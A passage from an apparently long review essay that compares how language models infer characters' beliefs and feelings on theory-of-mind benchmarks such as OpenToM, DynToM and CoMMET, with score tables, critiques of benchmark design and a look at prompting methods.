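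Step-by-step reasoning helped less because it could leave out the character's point of view. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake hidden inside. In its reasoning, GPT-4o wrote that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would keep away and call animal control. The reasoning mentioned that the snake was hidden but didn't address whether the neighbour could know about it.

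The results also varied with the setting. In stories about health products, models predicted people's actions almost as well as they recognised what those people knew. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models more alert in such cases. Whatever the reason, the models could connect ignorance with behaviour in some settings but not others, which suggests they have some idea that people act on what they know.

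As in the test with Mark and his dog, the characters are always unaware of the hidden fact, so a model that simply assumed they were unaware would score well. This may inflate both the awareness scores and the gains from the reminder.

The judgement question may also be ambiguous. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "Did Mary act sensibly, given what she knew?" or "Was buying those chips a good idea?" A model that answers the second question will say no, even if it understands Mary. That could be why the reminder barely helped Llama 3.1, which was still wrong about three-quarters of the time. People answered the three questions more consistently than the models, so they apparently had less trouble with the wording. I would still put more weight on the predictions than on the judgements.

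A less charitable explanation for the gap is that some models have no single understanding of the character to apply. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tested this by asking GPT-4o to reason in both directions, from a mental state to an action and from an action back to a mental state. The two should fit together according to Bayes' rule:

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

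Suppose a model predicts that shoppers who know about the mould will report it and that those who don't will pay. If it is then told that Mary paid, it should infer that she probably did not know. GPT-4o failed this kind of check in two sets of experiments. It also failed an easier version, in which only one of the mental states it inferred had to lead it to predict the original action. The study concludes that GPT-4o's predictions of actions are unrelated to its inferences about mental states.

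If that is right, "failure to apply" is a slightly misleading description of GPT-4o, because it implies that the model worked out what Mary knows and then did not use it. The model may instead have answered each question from a separate set of associations. But the reminder raised its score on questions such as what Mary will do next from 49.5% to 82.8%, so it can at least use a belief stated in the prompt. This study tested only GPT-4o, and newer models may be more consistent.

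Missing knowledge seems the least likely explanation for the mistakes of models from GPT-4 onwards. These models know that insults hurt and that shoppers avoid mouldy food. GPT-4's trouble with faux pas came mostly from caution, which better wording removed. The errors in SimpleToM look more like a failure to account for what the character knows. This is the more serious problem for stories, because a reader rarely asks whether Mary knows about the mould before wondering how she feels.

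SimpleToM does not ask about feelings, so we can only guess that a model that expects Mary to report the mould would also expect her to be disgusted. OpenToM asks how Sam feels about losing the duck, but not whether he knows why Amy took it. So when a model wrongly says that he is pleased, we cannot tell whether it thinks he knows about her kind intention or whether it failed to consider what he knows. Asking both questions about the same story would show which it is.

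## Is a feeling harder to work out than an object's location?

Where a character thinks an object is depends only on what they have seen, heard or worked out about it. How they feel also depends on what they wanted, what they expected and how they get on with the other people involved, so feelings ought to be harder for models to work out. In Xu and colleagues' OpenToM tests, models from 2023 given a plain prompt did no worse on attitudes than on locations, after allowing for guessing. Step-by-step reasoning and extra training then removed most of the location errors but few of the attitude errors. These results support a narrower claim than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that feelings were harder for the models.

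### One story in two tables

Here is an invented story in five events:

1. On the evening before an audition, Nora puts her cello in the hall cupboard.
2. She sees her brother Ben carry it to his bedroom. He damaged it last month and promised not to touch it again.
3. Nora goes for a walk. While she is out, Ben takes the cello to a friend who repairs instruments.
4. Nora comes home and looks in Ben's bedroom. Neither Ben nor the cello is there.
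5. Ben comes back, and Nora watches him put the cello in the hall cupboard. It has new strings.

This is where Nora thinks the cello is after each event:

| Event | What Nora learns | Where she thinks it is | Where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She puts it away herself | Hall cupboard | Hall cupboard |
| 2 | Ben has moved it | Ben's bedroom | Ben's bedroom |
| 3 | Nothing | Ben's bedroom | The friend's house |
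| 4 | It is not in Ben's bedroom | She doesn't know | The friend's house |
| 5 | Ben has put it back | Hall cupboard | Hall cupboard |

Whenever Nora learns something new about the cello's location, it replaces her earlier belief, so someone who read only the fifth event could fill in the last row.

Her feelings are different:

| Event | What she probably feels | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
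| 1 | Nervous or excited | The audition and how well prepared she is |
| 2 | Annoyed and uneasy | The damage, Ben's promise, the audition |
| 3 | Still annoyed, perhaps calmer | Event 2 and her temperament |
| 4 | Alarmed and angrier | The audition, the promise, the failed search |
| 5 | Relieved, and perhaps touched, still angry or ashamed of suspecting him | All of the above, the new strings, and how she and Ben get on |

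Someone who had read only the fifth event might say Nora is pleased about the strings, and would miss her relief. If the audition were a month away, every entry in the first table would stay the same, but Nora would probably be irritated instead of alarmed when she can't find the cello. In terms of appraisal theory, the audition makes the cello's absence matter to her goals, and the broken promise gives her someone to blame.

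The last row also has several defensible answers, whereas "hall cupboard" is the only correct location. OpenToM has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its annotators agreed on 99% of first-order location questions and 87% of attitude questions, even though the attitude questions offer only three answers.

However, feelings can also be easier to guess. Suppose a model wrongly treats Nora as knowing about the friend who repairs instruments. After the third event it will give the wrong location, but it may still describe her as annoyed, because people usually are when someone takes their things without asking. A mistake about what a character knows makes the location answer wrong if it changes where she would look, but a label as broad as "annoyed" or "negative" is often still correct.

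### OpenToM's scores with a plain prompt

OpenToM asks 23 questions about each story, one of which is about the observer's attitude. The coarse location questions ask whether a character thinks the object is still in its initial location, and the exact ones ask where the character thinks it is. The multi-hop questions are the ones about fullness and accessibility described in the previous section.

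GPT-4-Turbo had a macro F1 of 0.643 on first-order coarse location and 0.544 on attitude, which makes attitudes look harder. But the location question has two possible answers and the attitude question has three, so random guessing scores 0.491 on one and 0.328 on the other. People's scores differ as well. A fairer measure is how far a model gets from guessing towards the human score:

share = (model − guessing) / (human − guessing)

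For GPT-4-Turbo this gives:

- coarse location: (0.643 − 0.491) / (0.990 − 0.491) ≈ 0.30
- attitude: (0.544 − 0.328) / (0.862 − 0.328) ≈ 0.40

On this measure, GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better on attitudes than on location. The difference could easily be chance, because its scores on both varied by about 0.06 from one sample of 50 stories to the next. But the other five models also did better on attitudes. Four of them, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the three versions of Llama 2, did worse than guessing on coarse location.

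On location, GPT-4-Turbo's F1 was 0.464 higher for questions about the mover than for questions about the observer, and the difference was about 0.7 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and the largest Llama 2. The mover always knows that the object has moved, but the observer may not have seen it happen. The models were probably giving the object's real location, which is the mistake young children make about Sally's marble.

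The models could not make that mistake on the attitude questions, which instruct them to assume that the observer saw the move. So location questions mostly test whether a model can work out what a character saw, while attitude questions test whether it can work out how the character would react.

The multi-hop results are another reason not to read much into the plain scores. On first-order multi-hop questions, GPT-4-Turbo got about 61% of the way from guessing to the human score, twice as far as on coarse location. This is odd, because both kinds of question require knowing whether a character is aware of the move. Its multi-hop scores for movers and observers also differed by only 0.009. So GPT-4-Turbo could take into account what the observer had seen when asked about a container's fullness, but often did not when asked whether the object had moved. Its low score on coarse location probably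 has as much to do with the questions' wording as with its ability.

### What reasoning and training repair

The differences are much larger with chain-of-thought prompting ("step by step" in this table) or fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B by training it further on OpenToM questions with their answers, then tested it on questions held back from that training.

| Question | Guessing | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | People |
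|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse location, first-order | 0.491 | 0.643 | 0.942 | 0.391 | 0.978 | 0.990 |
| Coarse location, second-order | 0.467 | 0.442 | 0.828 | 0.355 | 0.749 | 0.993 |
| Multi-hop, first-order | 0.345 | 0.658 | 0.835 | 0.301 | 0.936 | 0.855 |
| Multi-hop, second-order | 0.323 | 0.637 | 0.755 | 0.229 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Attitude | 0.328 | 0.544 | 0.580 | 0.375 | 0.547 | 0.862 |

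With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo got about 90% of the way from guessing to the human score on first-order coarse location, up from 30%. On attitude, it got 47% of the way, up from 40%. Fine-tuning also improved location more than attitude. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 0.391 to 0.978 on first-order coarse location, almost the human score, but only from 0.375 to 0.547 on attitude, about 41% of the way from guessing to the human score.

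Xu and colleagues expected attitudes to be harder to learn, so they included 5,960 attitude items in the training material and only 1,192 of each other type. But the attitude items were ten copies each of 596 questions, so the model saw fewer different questions about attitudes than about coarse location, which may have lowered its attitude score. However, their description suggests that they made the copies before setting aside a fifth of the items for testing. If so, many of the test questions also appeared in training, which should have raised the score.

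Disagreement over the correct answers is probably not the main cause either. People agreed about as well on first-order multi-hop questions (0.855) as on attitudes (0.862), and the fine-tuned model still reached 0.936 on the multi-hop questions. But a program had derived many of those answers by rule, which makes them easier to learn than a judgement about what counts as "neutral".

A more likely reason is that reasoning helps with the part of the problem that can be written down as a list. To find out where Nora thinks the cello is, a model can check which events she saw and keep the last location. Every step has a definite answer in the text. Once the model has established that Sam saw Amy take the duck he loves, it has to judge how he would react, which it can't do by checking more events. Writing out the story again may even draw the model's attention to Amy's good intentions.

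Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, tested this more directly. Their prompt asks the model to spell out what a character knows and does not know before it answers. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on first-order questions and attitudes, as F1 scores out of 100:

| Question | Plain prompt | Step by step | Spelling out what the character doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse location | 43.9 | 59.1 | 85.4 |
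| Exact location | 51.5 | 51.2 | 77.1 |
| Multi-hop | 46.8 | 52.5 | 68.0 |
| Attitude | 41.0 | 46.8 | 52.1 |

The score for coarse location nearly doubled, while the attitude score rose by 11 points. Jeon and Lee point out that the attitude questions often assume the character has access to the relevant events, so keeping track of what the character knows matters less. Part of the contrast therefore comes from how OpenToM words its questions. If a question asked how Sam feels at the end of the story, the model would have to work out whether he saw Amy take the duck, and a reminder of what he knows would presumably help more.

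Even with this kind of help, a model still has to infer a character's reaction from a known event. The models of 2023 were still far below people at this, even though OpenToM makes it fairly easy. Xu and colleagues deliberately wrote stories in which the attitude follows from a single recent action, and they note that real emotions may depend on several events over a long period. Nora's relief would be harder to infer than the attitudes in these stories.

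Reasoning does not reliably help even with the other questions, since *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that wrong answers on theory-of-mind tasks were concentrated among the longest chains of reasoning.

More recent results for small models also don't show that attitudes are harder from the start. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss 20B on OpenToM. With a plain prompt, accuracy on attitude questions ranged from 0.8 percentage points below accuracy on first-order multi-hop questions to 8.5 points above it. But Qwen and Llama got only 38% and 41% of the multi-hop questions right, and guessing would get about a third, so for them the small gap mostly means that they did badly on both.

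The same study gave the models up to four related questions with their answers before the test question. Qwen's multi-hop accuracy rose by 28.5 points and Llama's by 20.6. Their overall scores, which also include attitude questions, rose by 19.9 and 13.9 points, so accuracy on attitude questions probably rose less. This matches the pattern in the older models.

### Exact locations also stayed low

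Neither reasoning nor training improved answers about exact locations much, so they don't fix every problem models have with the physical world. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned step by step, its score fell from 0.507 to 0.450 on first-order questions and from 0.269 to 0.187 on second-order questions. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2 13B's first-order score only from 0.545 to 0.600.

One reason is that the stories describe places at several levels. In the full version of the duck story, the duck goes from the front yard to the living room and also from a bucket to Amy's backpack. Some stories add a move between houses. A model that answers "the living room" when the answer key has "Amy's backpack" is marked wrong, even though it has not misunderstood what Sam believes.

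The human score of 0.990 does not show how often people would do the same, because they may never have had to choose between the room and the backpack. The score is identical for coarse and exact locations, and a program filled in the exact answers from people's answers to the coarse questions.

The share used above doesn't work here either. OpenToM gives 0.000 as the score for guessing, presumably because the guesses came from all the places in the benchmark. A model that has read the story would choose between the few places the story mentions and score much higher.

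Ambiguous places explain only part of the errors. Jeon and Lee's prompt raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 51.5 to 77.1 on the same kind of question without changing the answer key, so some of the errors must have been about what the character knew. Models also contradicted themselves, for example by answering that a character thinks the object has moved and then naming its original place. The results on exact locations show that "physical" questions are not a single easy category.

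### Emotion questions that were easier than belief questions

Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, found what looks like the opposite of Xu and colleagues' conclusion. They put 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks to 12 models and grouped the questions by the mental state they concern. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 79.5% of the emotion questions correctly and 63.5% of the belief questions. All seven of the ordinary language models did better on emotions, by 13 to 22 percentage points. (The other five models pick from a list of options instead of writing text.)

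However, the belief questions come from eight benchmarks and the emotion questions from only three. Some of the other benchmarks are very hard for Luna. On the belief questions from FANToM, which have two options each, it got just 24% right. Comparing the two categories within the three benchmarks that contain both removes most of the difference:

| Benchmark | Luna on beliefs | Luna on emotions |
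|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 81.7% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| CogToM | 70.7% | 90.9% |
| Average | 77.6% | 79.5% |

Luna scored 14 points lower on emotions in ToMBench but 20 points higher in CogToM. Which category is harder evidently depends on who wrote the questions. An emotion question can be as simple as how someone feels after losing a race, while a belief question can require the reader to follow a long conversation that people keep leaving and rejoining.

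OpenToM is also one of the nine benchmarks, but its questions do not appear under emotions. The attitude questions seem to be the 149 that Chung and colleagues filed under goals, desires and intentions, since there are 149 stories and OpenToM asks about attitude once per story. The belief group has 16 questions per story, which matches the number of coarse location and multi-hop questions. Here are the results for four of the models:

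| Model | Coarse location and multi-hop | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.9% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1% | 49.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.5% | 49.7% |

All seven language models did worse on attitude questions than on the other group of questions, by 3 to 13 points. Guessing accounts for about 4 of those points, because a quarter of the questions in the other group have only two possible answers. Luna's remaining difference is far too small to distinguish from chance with 149 attitude questions. The remaining differences for DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 are larger and probably real.

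These results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. Most of the language models in the study are small or old, and Luna ran at a low reasoning setting. GPT-3.5's results are also suspiciously good. Although it dates from 2023, it scored slightly higher than Luna over all nine benchmarks, 71.6% to 70.9%, and had the best score of all 12 models on OpenToM. It also did well on ToMATO and CogToM, whose answers it cannot have memorised because they appeared in 2025 and 2026. Until someone explains this, comparisons within one model are safer to rely on than the ranking.

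### Separating the mind from the events

All these comparisons share a weakness, because their questions about feelings and locations differ in more than subject. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) introduces StorySim, a tool that avoids this problem for beliefs. It generates stories in which characters walk in and out of rooms, along with questions about either a belief or the event that produced it.

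Suppose Bob and Charlie are in a room with Alice and see her leave for another room. Charlie later meets Alice somewhere else, without Bob. The mental-state question is where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. The matching world-state question is where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Both questions have the same answer, but only the mental-state question requires the model to work out which event shaped Bob's belief.

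Getachew and Saparov tested models including GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several versions of Qwen 3.5 on 100 such stories, each with 100 events. Every model did better on the world-state questions than on the mental-state questions, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 were only 9 percentage points apart. Twelve students who answered mental-state questions about StorySim stories averaged 96%.

So models score lower when a question is about a character's mind, even if the answer is a room. This fits the idea that much of the difficulty in OpenToM's location questions comes from deciding what a character knows. But GPT-5.4 got 19 of the world-state questions wrong and still answered the mental-state version correctly for 10 of those stories. That should rarely happen if the world-state question were only an easier part of the mental-state question.

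Models also lose some points for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds. In a related test with the same kind of story, GPT-4 often replied that there was not enough information, and DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of space while still retracing everyone's movements. When the models named a wrong room, it was often the first one where the characters had met.

StorySim has no questions about feelings, but it has some about what a character wants. In one story, Bob enters a room just after Frank does, then follows him into the hallway and another room while other characters come and go. The question is whom Bob is trying to follow. Such questions were the hardest of StorySim's theory-of-mind tasks for every model tested on them, and first-order questions about a person's location were generally the easiest. These tasks are not matched as closely as the belief questions, so the wording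 may explain some of the difference. But the answer also depends on several events together, as with Nora's relief, because no single event shows that Bob is following Frank.

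## Do models follow feelings that change over several events?

Each attitude in OpenToM follows from a single recent action, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation of their benchmark. The stories are also always in chronological order, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can infer from a flashback why a character has been angry all along.

A longer story can make a feeling harder to infer in several ways. If Ruth misses Tom's birthday party, Tom may be annoyed. Adding two pages about the decorations doesn't change his feeling, but it gives a model more text to search. If Ruth also missed his last two parties, the model has to combine three events to explain his annoyance. And if Tom learns the next day that Ruth was in hospital, his annoyance gives way to worry and perhaps guilt. The model then has to update the feeling but also keep track of the earlier one, because any guilt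 would be about having been annoyed.

A story can require a model to search, combine or revise without requiring all three. Understanding a feeling in a long novel may depend on finding a single sentence, whereas there is little to search in Tom's story, which sets up his guilt in only three sentences. Most studies test at least two of these difficulties at once.

### The same stories at greater length

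Xu and colleagues came close to testing length alone. They took 100 OpenToM plots and had GPT-4-Turbo write longer stories from them, averaging 492 tokens instead of 194. The characters, their personalities and their preferences stayed the same. These are the macro F1 scores for attitudes and, for comparison, for first-order questions about exact locations:

| Model | Attitude, original | Attitude, longer | Exact location, original | Exact location, longer |
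|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.404 | 0.352 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.375 | 0.331 | 0.545 | 0.377 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.415 | 0.507 | 0.534 | 0.387 |
| Mixtral | 0.476 | 0.444 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.410 | 0.382 | 0.515 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.544 | 0.580 | 0.507 | 0.492 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant narration makes both exact locations and emotions harder to work out. The location scores fit this suggestion, falling for five of the six models. GPT-4-Turbo also got worse at identifying whether a character thinks the object has moved, and its score fell from 0.643 to 0.522. The attitude scores do not support the suggestion. They fell for four models and rose for two, and the six changes average almost zero. Three of the changes are smaller than the typical variation between samples of the original stories.

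The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the original stories and some of the extra text affects how the characters seem to feel. In one of the longer stories, Abraham hates melon and shuts a slice away in a shed while Marcos, who loves it, looks on. The narrator then mentions "a curious gaze that held no judgment", which suggests a neutral attitude even though Marcos has just lost something he loves. Even the longer stories take up only about a page, far less than the extracts from novels in CharToM-QA, so they provide little evidence of how well models can search a whole book.

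### Five linked scenes

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynToM, a benchmark that tests whether models can follow a character's state of mind as it changes. It has 1,100 stories of five scenes each and 78,100 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4-Turbo first planned what the main character believes, feels, intends and does in each scene, and what causes each change. It then wrote a short background and some dialogue to fit each part of the plan. Four annotators rated the results, and the researchers then discarded about 15% of the plans and 11% of the scenes.

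In the paper's main example, Angela, a hairdresser, meets Kevin, a construction worker, because he seems unhappy in his job. He tells her he feels stuck. The plan lists Angela's emotion as concern. A month later she asks whether things have improved, and Kevin says they have got worse and he now dreads going to work. Angela has looked up training programmes for him. The plan now lists her emotion as "growing concern and worried".

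The question is how her emotion changed between the two scenes. In the simplified version that the paper prints, the possible answers are that it did not change, that it went from concern to sadness, and that it went from concern to growing concern and worry. The last answer is correct. To reach it, a model has to identify and compare both feelings. It also has to combine the scenes, because what Kevin said a month earlier is part of what makes his news worrying.

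But the distinction is subtle. Angela already says in the first scene that she has been "a bit worried", so a reader could reasonably object that her feeling has grown stronger without becoming a different one. She also doesn't have to revise anything, since the second conversation only confirms what she feared.

Each story comes with 71 questions. Twenty ask what the character believes, feels, intends or does in a single scene. Most of the other 51 ask whether one of these states changed between neighbouring scenes, why it changed, or how it developed over all five. Some ask how one state influenced another, such as how a belief affected a feeling. Xiao and colleagues tested ten models, and ten graduate students answered the questions for 30% of the stories. These are the percentages correct with a plain prompt:

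| State of mind | People, one scene | People, change | GPT-4o, one scene | GPT-4o, change | Ten models, one scene | Ten models, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 83.8 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 44.5 | 41.7 | 25.8 |
| Emotion | 89.5 | 78.7 | 91.7 | 45.8 | 54.7 | 25.8 |
| Intention | 79.0 | 73.8 | 87.5 | 51.9 | 45.0 | 24.0 |
| Action | 76.7 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 23.0 |

Across all questions, people scored 77.7%, GPT-4o 64.0% and the average model 33.0%. GPT-4o was slightly better than people at identifying an emotion in one scene, but scored 33 points lower than people on questions about how emotions change.

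The average model's scores on questions about change were similar for all four states. Xiao and colleagues point out that, compared with single scenes, its score fell furthest for emotions, by 28.9 points, but it fell almost as far for actions, by 28.3 points. The emotion score had further to fall because models did best on emotions in single scenes. So the results do not suggest that feelings are harder to follow over time than beliefs or intentions.

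### What the questions about change measure

Models did well on emotions in single scenes partly because the text often names the emotion. In another of the published stories, a student called Melissa is "anxious and insecure about her future" in the background to the first scene, and feels "slightly optimistic and appreciated" in the second. A model only has to find these words to answer correctly, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's lead over people on such questions may come from matching words in this way.

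The answer options are one reason that comparing two feelings was hard even when both were in the text. The question about Melissa is why her emotion changed between the first two scenes, and it has 16 options. In the correct one, a positive interaction with her friend Jerry affected her emotions. In others, Jerry's reassurance changed her belief, or feeling appreciated changed her intention. These also fit the story, but they explain a change in something other than her emotion. GPT-4o chose the option about feeling appreciated, which answers a different question, so its error doesn't show that it misunderstood why Melissa felt better.

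The instructions may have lowered scores further, because they told models to reply with "a, b, c or d", although the options for Melissa's question run to p. The weakest model, DeepSeek-V2, scored 7.2% overall, which is worse than guessing among eight options, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Low scores like this pull down the ten-model average. On the emotion questions, the students scored only 11 points lower on change than on single scenes, so the difficulty could be overcome. Still, DynToM's scores reflect both the ability to follow a change and the ability to tell very similar options apart.

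Xiao and colleagues also took a set of questions about change and grouped each with the simpler questions it depends on. GPT-4o got everything right in only 13% to 17% of the groups, depending on the state of mind. In another 13% to 18%, it answered all the simpler questions correctly but missed the change, so it got the simpler questions right in at most about a third of the groups. The table suggests a much higher share, because a model that identifies an emotion correctly 92% of the time should get both of two scenes right about 84% of the time. The groups may include other, harder questions, so they do not show clearly where GPT-4o's reasoning broke down.

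A further experiment comes closer to separating search from the rest. The researchers made stories with seven scenes and then cut them to the first four. The questions concerned changes within those four scenes, so the deleted text was not needed. These are GPT-4o's scores for all states of mind together:

| Change between | Seven scenes | Cut to four |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes 1 and 2 | 56% | 53% |
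| Scenes 2 and 3 | 45% | 54% |
| Scenes 3 and 4 | 26% | 47% |

So later events interfered with GPT-4o's answers about the middle of the story. But part of the improvement may again come from the answer options. The wrong options are taken from other scenes, and could be easier to rule out once those scenes are deleted.

For the five-scene stories in the main benchmark, removing the last scene raised scores by only one to three points. GPT-4o answered correctly about 55% of the time even with only four short scenes to read. The amount of text therefore explains little of its trouble following changing feelings in the main test. More likely, it mainly has difficulty combining the scenes and choosing between the options.

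Models do not always do worse on questions about change. When Saxena and colleagues tested small open models on 3,000 DynToM questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.3 points higher on questions about change than on questions about single scenes. Overall, it got 36% of the questions right, and GPT-oss 20B got 13%, about what guessing would give. Small models may therefore be a poor guide to which kind of question is harder.

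### Newer models on DynToM

The gap between people and the best model has since closed. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) tested four newer models on 20 of the stories, with 1,420 questions in total. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 84.35%. The students had scored 77.7% on a different and much larger sample.

Wang and Tong do not give separate scores for emotions or for change as a whole, but Gemini's overall score of 84.35% puts a lower limit on its score for change. Twenty of every 71 questions are about a single scene. Even if Gemini got all of those right, it must have answered at least 78% of the others correctly. People scored between 74% and 79% on those other questions, depending on the state of mind. Gemini's errors could still be concentrated in the questions about emotions. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so some of its answers may have been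 in the model's training data.

The paper's own system scored 96.48%. It breaks each event down into possible interpretations by the character, rates 40 aspects of the character's state of mind, and then mixes the result with earlier states:

final state = (1 − λ) × reaction to the latest event + λ × weighted average of earlier reactions

The past never counts for more than half, because λ is at most 0.5. Older events have less weight, and they take from about 3 days to fade if they are trivial to 60 days if they are among the most important. This specifies how feelings combine, and it suits Angela, whose new worry adds to her earlier concern, better than it suits Tom. Learning that Ruth was in hospital should remove most of Tom's annoyance at once, but an average keeps some of it unless λ is close to zero.

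A score of 96% also needs careful interpretation because people agree with the answer key, which is the plan that GPT-4-Turbo wrote, only 78% of the time. A system that matches the key much better than people do may have learned how a language model describes feelings, as well as how feelings develop.

### Film scenes without the film

*MovieGraph-ToM* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing theory of mind over full-length films. It has about 65,000 questions on 30 films, and roughly a fifth of the questions are about emotions. The questions are based on a graph of each film's main events, their causes, and what the characters believed and felt. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the graphs, other models checked the entries, and a human expert or a specially trained model settled disagreements.

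For each question, MovieGraph-ToM gives models the relevant part of the script and up to five still images, but not the graph or the whole film. Someone watching the film has to notice a detail and remember it for an hour, whereas the models are spared most of that search. They still have to infer a feeling from the extract and, in some questions, link it to other events.

Under these conditions the models did very well on emotions:

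| Model | Emotion questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2% | 85.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 79.4% | 75.1% |

All ten models in the study scored higher on emotions than overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage because it also drafted the graph the answer key was based on. On a second measure, which appears to reflect how closely written answers match the reference, every model scored lowest on emotions out of the five main categories. This may be due as much to the measure as to the models, because the measure depends partly on shared wording and a feeling can be described correctly in many ways.

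The questions come in chains of up to three, with each follow-up building on the previous answer. Gemini's accuracy was 90% on opening questions and 93% at the third step, so following a chain of causes did not make it less accurate. But the average quality score of its answers fell from 0.89 to 0.76. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that models can reach the right conclusion without being able to explain the steps. Another possibility is that later questions more often require a written answer. No model's average score on written answers reached 0.7, the benchmark's threshold for a correct answer.

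Accuracy also fell sharply on what the paper calls multiple-choice questions, apparently those where more than one option can be right. Gemini's fell from 96% on questions where it had to choose one option to 71% on these, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 94% to 35%. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to convincing wrong options, but missing one of several right options would also lower accuracy. The paper does not split these scores by topic, but if emotions follow the same pattern, models will have more trouble with a character who is relieved, angry and ashamed at once than with one who is only afraid.

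MovieGraph-ToM has no separate score for how well models follow a feeling from one part of a film to another. Two other benchmarks are designed to address this. *LongEmo* (2026) has a task that tracks one character's emotions, and how strong they are, across distant scenes of a long video. *STAGE* (2026) uses full screenplays and compares ways of keeping track of a character, to measure how far errors build up when a model keeps updating its own earlier description.

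### Questions asked while the story unfolds

In the tests so far, the model reads everything before it answers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMET*, stop after each part of a story to ask a question, as psychologists do with children. The benchmark has 591 illustrated stories with an average of 3.3 question rounds, and 399 of them can be understood from the text alone. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question correctly. These are some of the results for the 399 stories without pictures:

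| Type of story | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Belief and emotion | 63% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| Second-order belief and desire | 25% | 29% | 48% | 57% |
| All types | 76% | 79% | 87% | 93% |

Each emotion story describes something that once happened to a child, and the model must predict how the child would feel if it happened again. This requires connecting one memory with one new event. Most of the models did this almost perfectly, but the stories are easy, so the scores show only that they can handle a short gap between cause and feeling.

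The low human scores should not be taken too seriously. Eight unpaid volunteers took part, and judging by the percentages, each of the first three human scores is based on eight answers. Some participants lost points by answering too briefly or overlooking a detail.

The stories about second-order belief and desire are more revealing, because in some of them a character's feelings change. In one, Leo tells his mother in a toy shop that he wants a red race car. While she is queuing, he changes his mind and shouts that he would prefer the blue robot, but she doesn't hear him. The race cars are sold out, so she buys a robot instead. She hands Leo the bag and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is sad. Then he opens the bag, finds the robot and looks very surprised. The question is why he is surprised.

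Leo thought his mother had heard him, so he took her apology to mean that there were no robots left. A few sentences from different parts of the story contain everything needed for this answer. The surprise is stated in the story, so the model only has to explain why Leo is surprised.

Most of the models' errors on this type of story came at this last question. They typically answered that Leo believed his mother did *not* know he had changed his mind. She didn't know, but Leo was unaware of that. The answer would explain his surprise, but it conflicts with the sadness he felt earlier. If he had known that she was still thinking of the race car, her apology would have given him no reason to think he had lost the robot.

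It is hard to say how much of this comes from the revision itself, because the same question also requires second-order reasoning, several facts and a written explanation. People did badly on it too. The scores are also unstable. Claude Opus 4.7 got 12 of the 21 stories right (57%) with text alone, but 6 (29%) when it was also given pictures.

CoMMET is also easier than ordinary reading because, after many of the questions, the model receives feedback on whether it was right and often on what the character actually thinks. In the stories without pictures, GPT-5.4 received this feedback after five wrong answers, and each time it got the next question right. An early misunderstanding therefore causes fewer later mistakes than it would in a novel, where nobody corrects the reader.

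*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) separates revision from the other difficulties more clearly, though it tests beliefs rather than feelings. It compares questions about what someone believes now with questions about what they believed before they learned something new. Six models were reliable on current beliefs but much less accurate on earlier ones, and larger models had the same problem. The results suggest that the latest update interferes with recall of what came before. If the same is true for feelings, a model may recognise that Leo is pleased with the robot but miss that he is relieved, because relief depends on what he feared a moment earlier.

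## Does step-by-step reasoning, prompting or training close the gap?

Researchers have tried special prompts, reasoning models, written records of a character's state of mind, and extra training to help models work out what happened, what the character knows about it, and how the character would react emotionally. On questions about feelings, most gains are a few percentage points.

### Filtering the story or splitting the question

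In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced a prompting method called SimToM. It is based on the psychological theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. The model first filters the story down to what the character knows, then answers the question. This targets the second step, and they found that it worked substantially better than existing methods on the benchmarks they used.

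Self-Ask is a more general method. The prompt tells the model to break the question into sub-questions, answer each one and combine the answers. When Sam sees Amy put his beloved rubber duck in her backpack, useful sub-questions would be "Does Sam like the duck?", "What did he see Amy do?" and "Does he know why she did it?" Self-Ask can help with any of the three steps, but the model chooses the sub-questions, so it may leave out the one about what Sam doesn't know.

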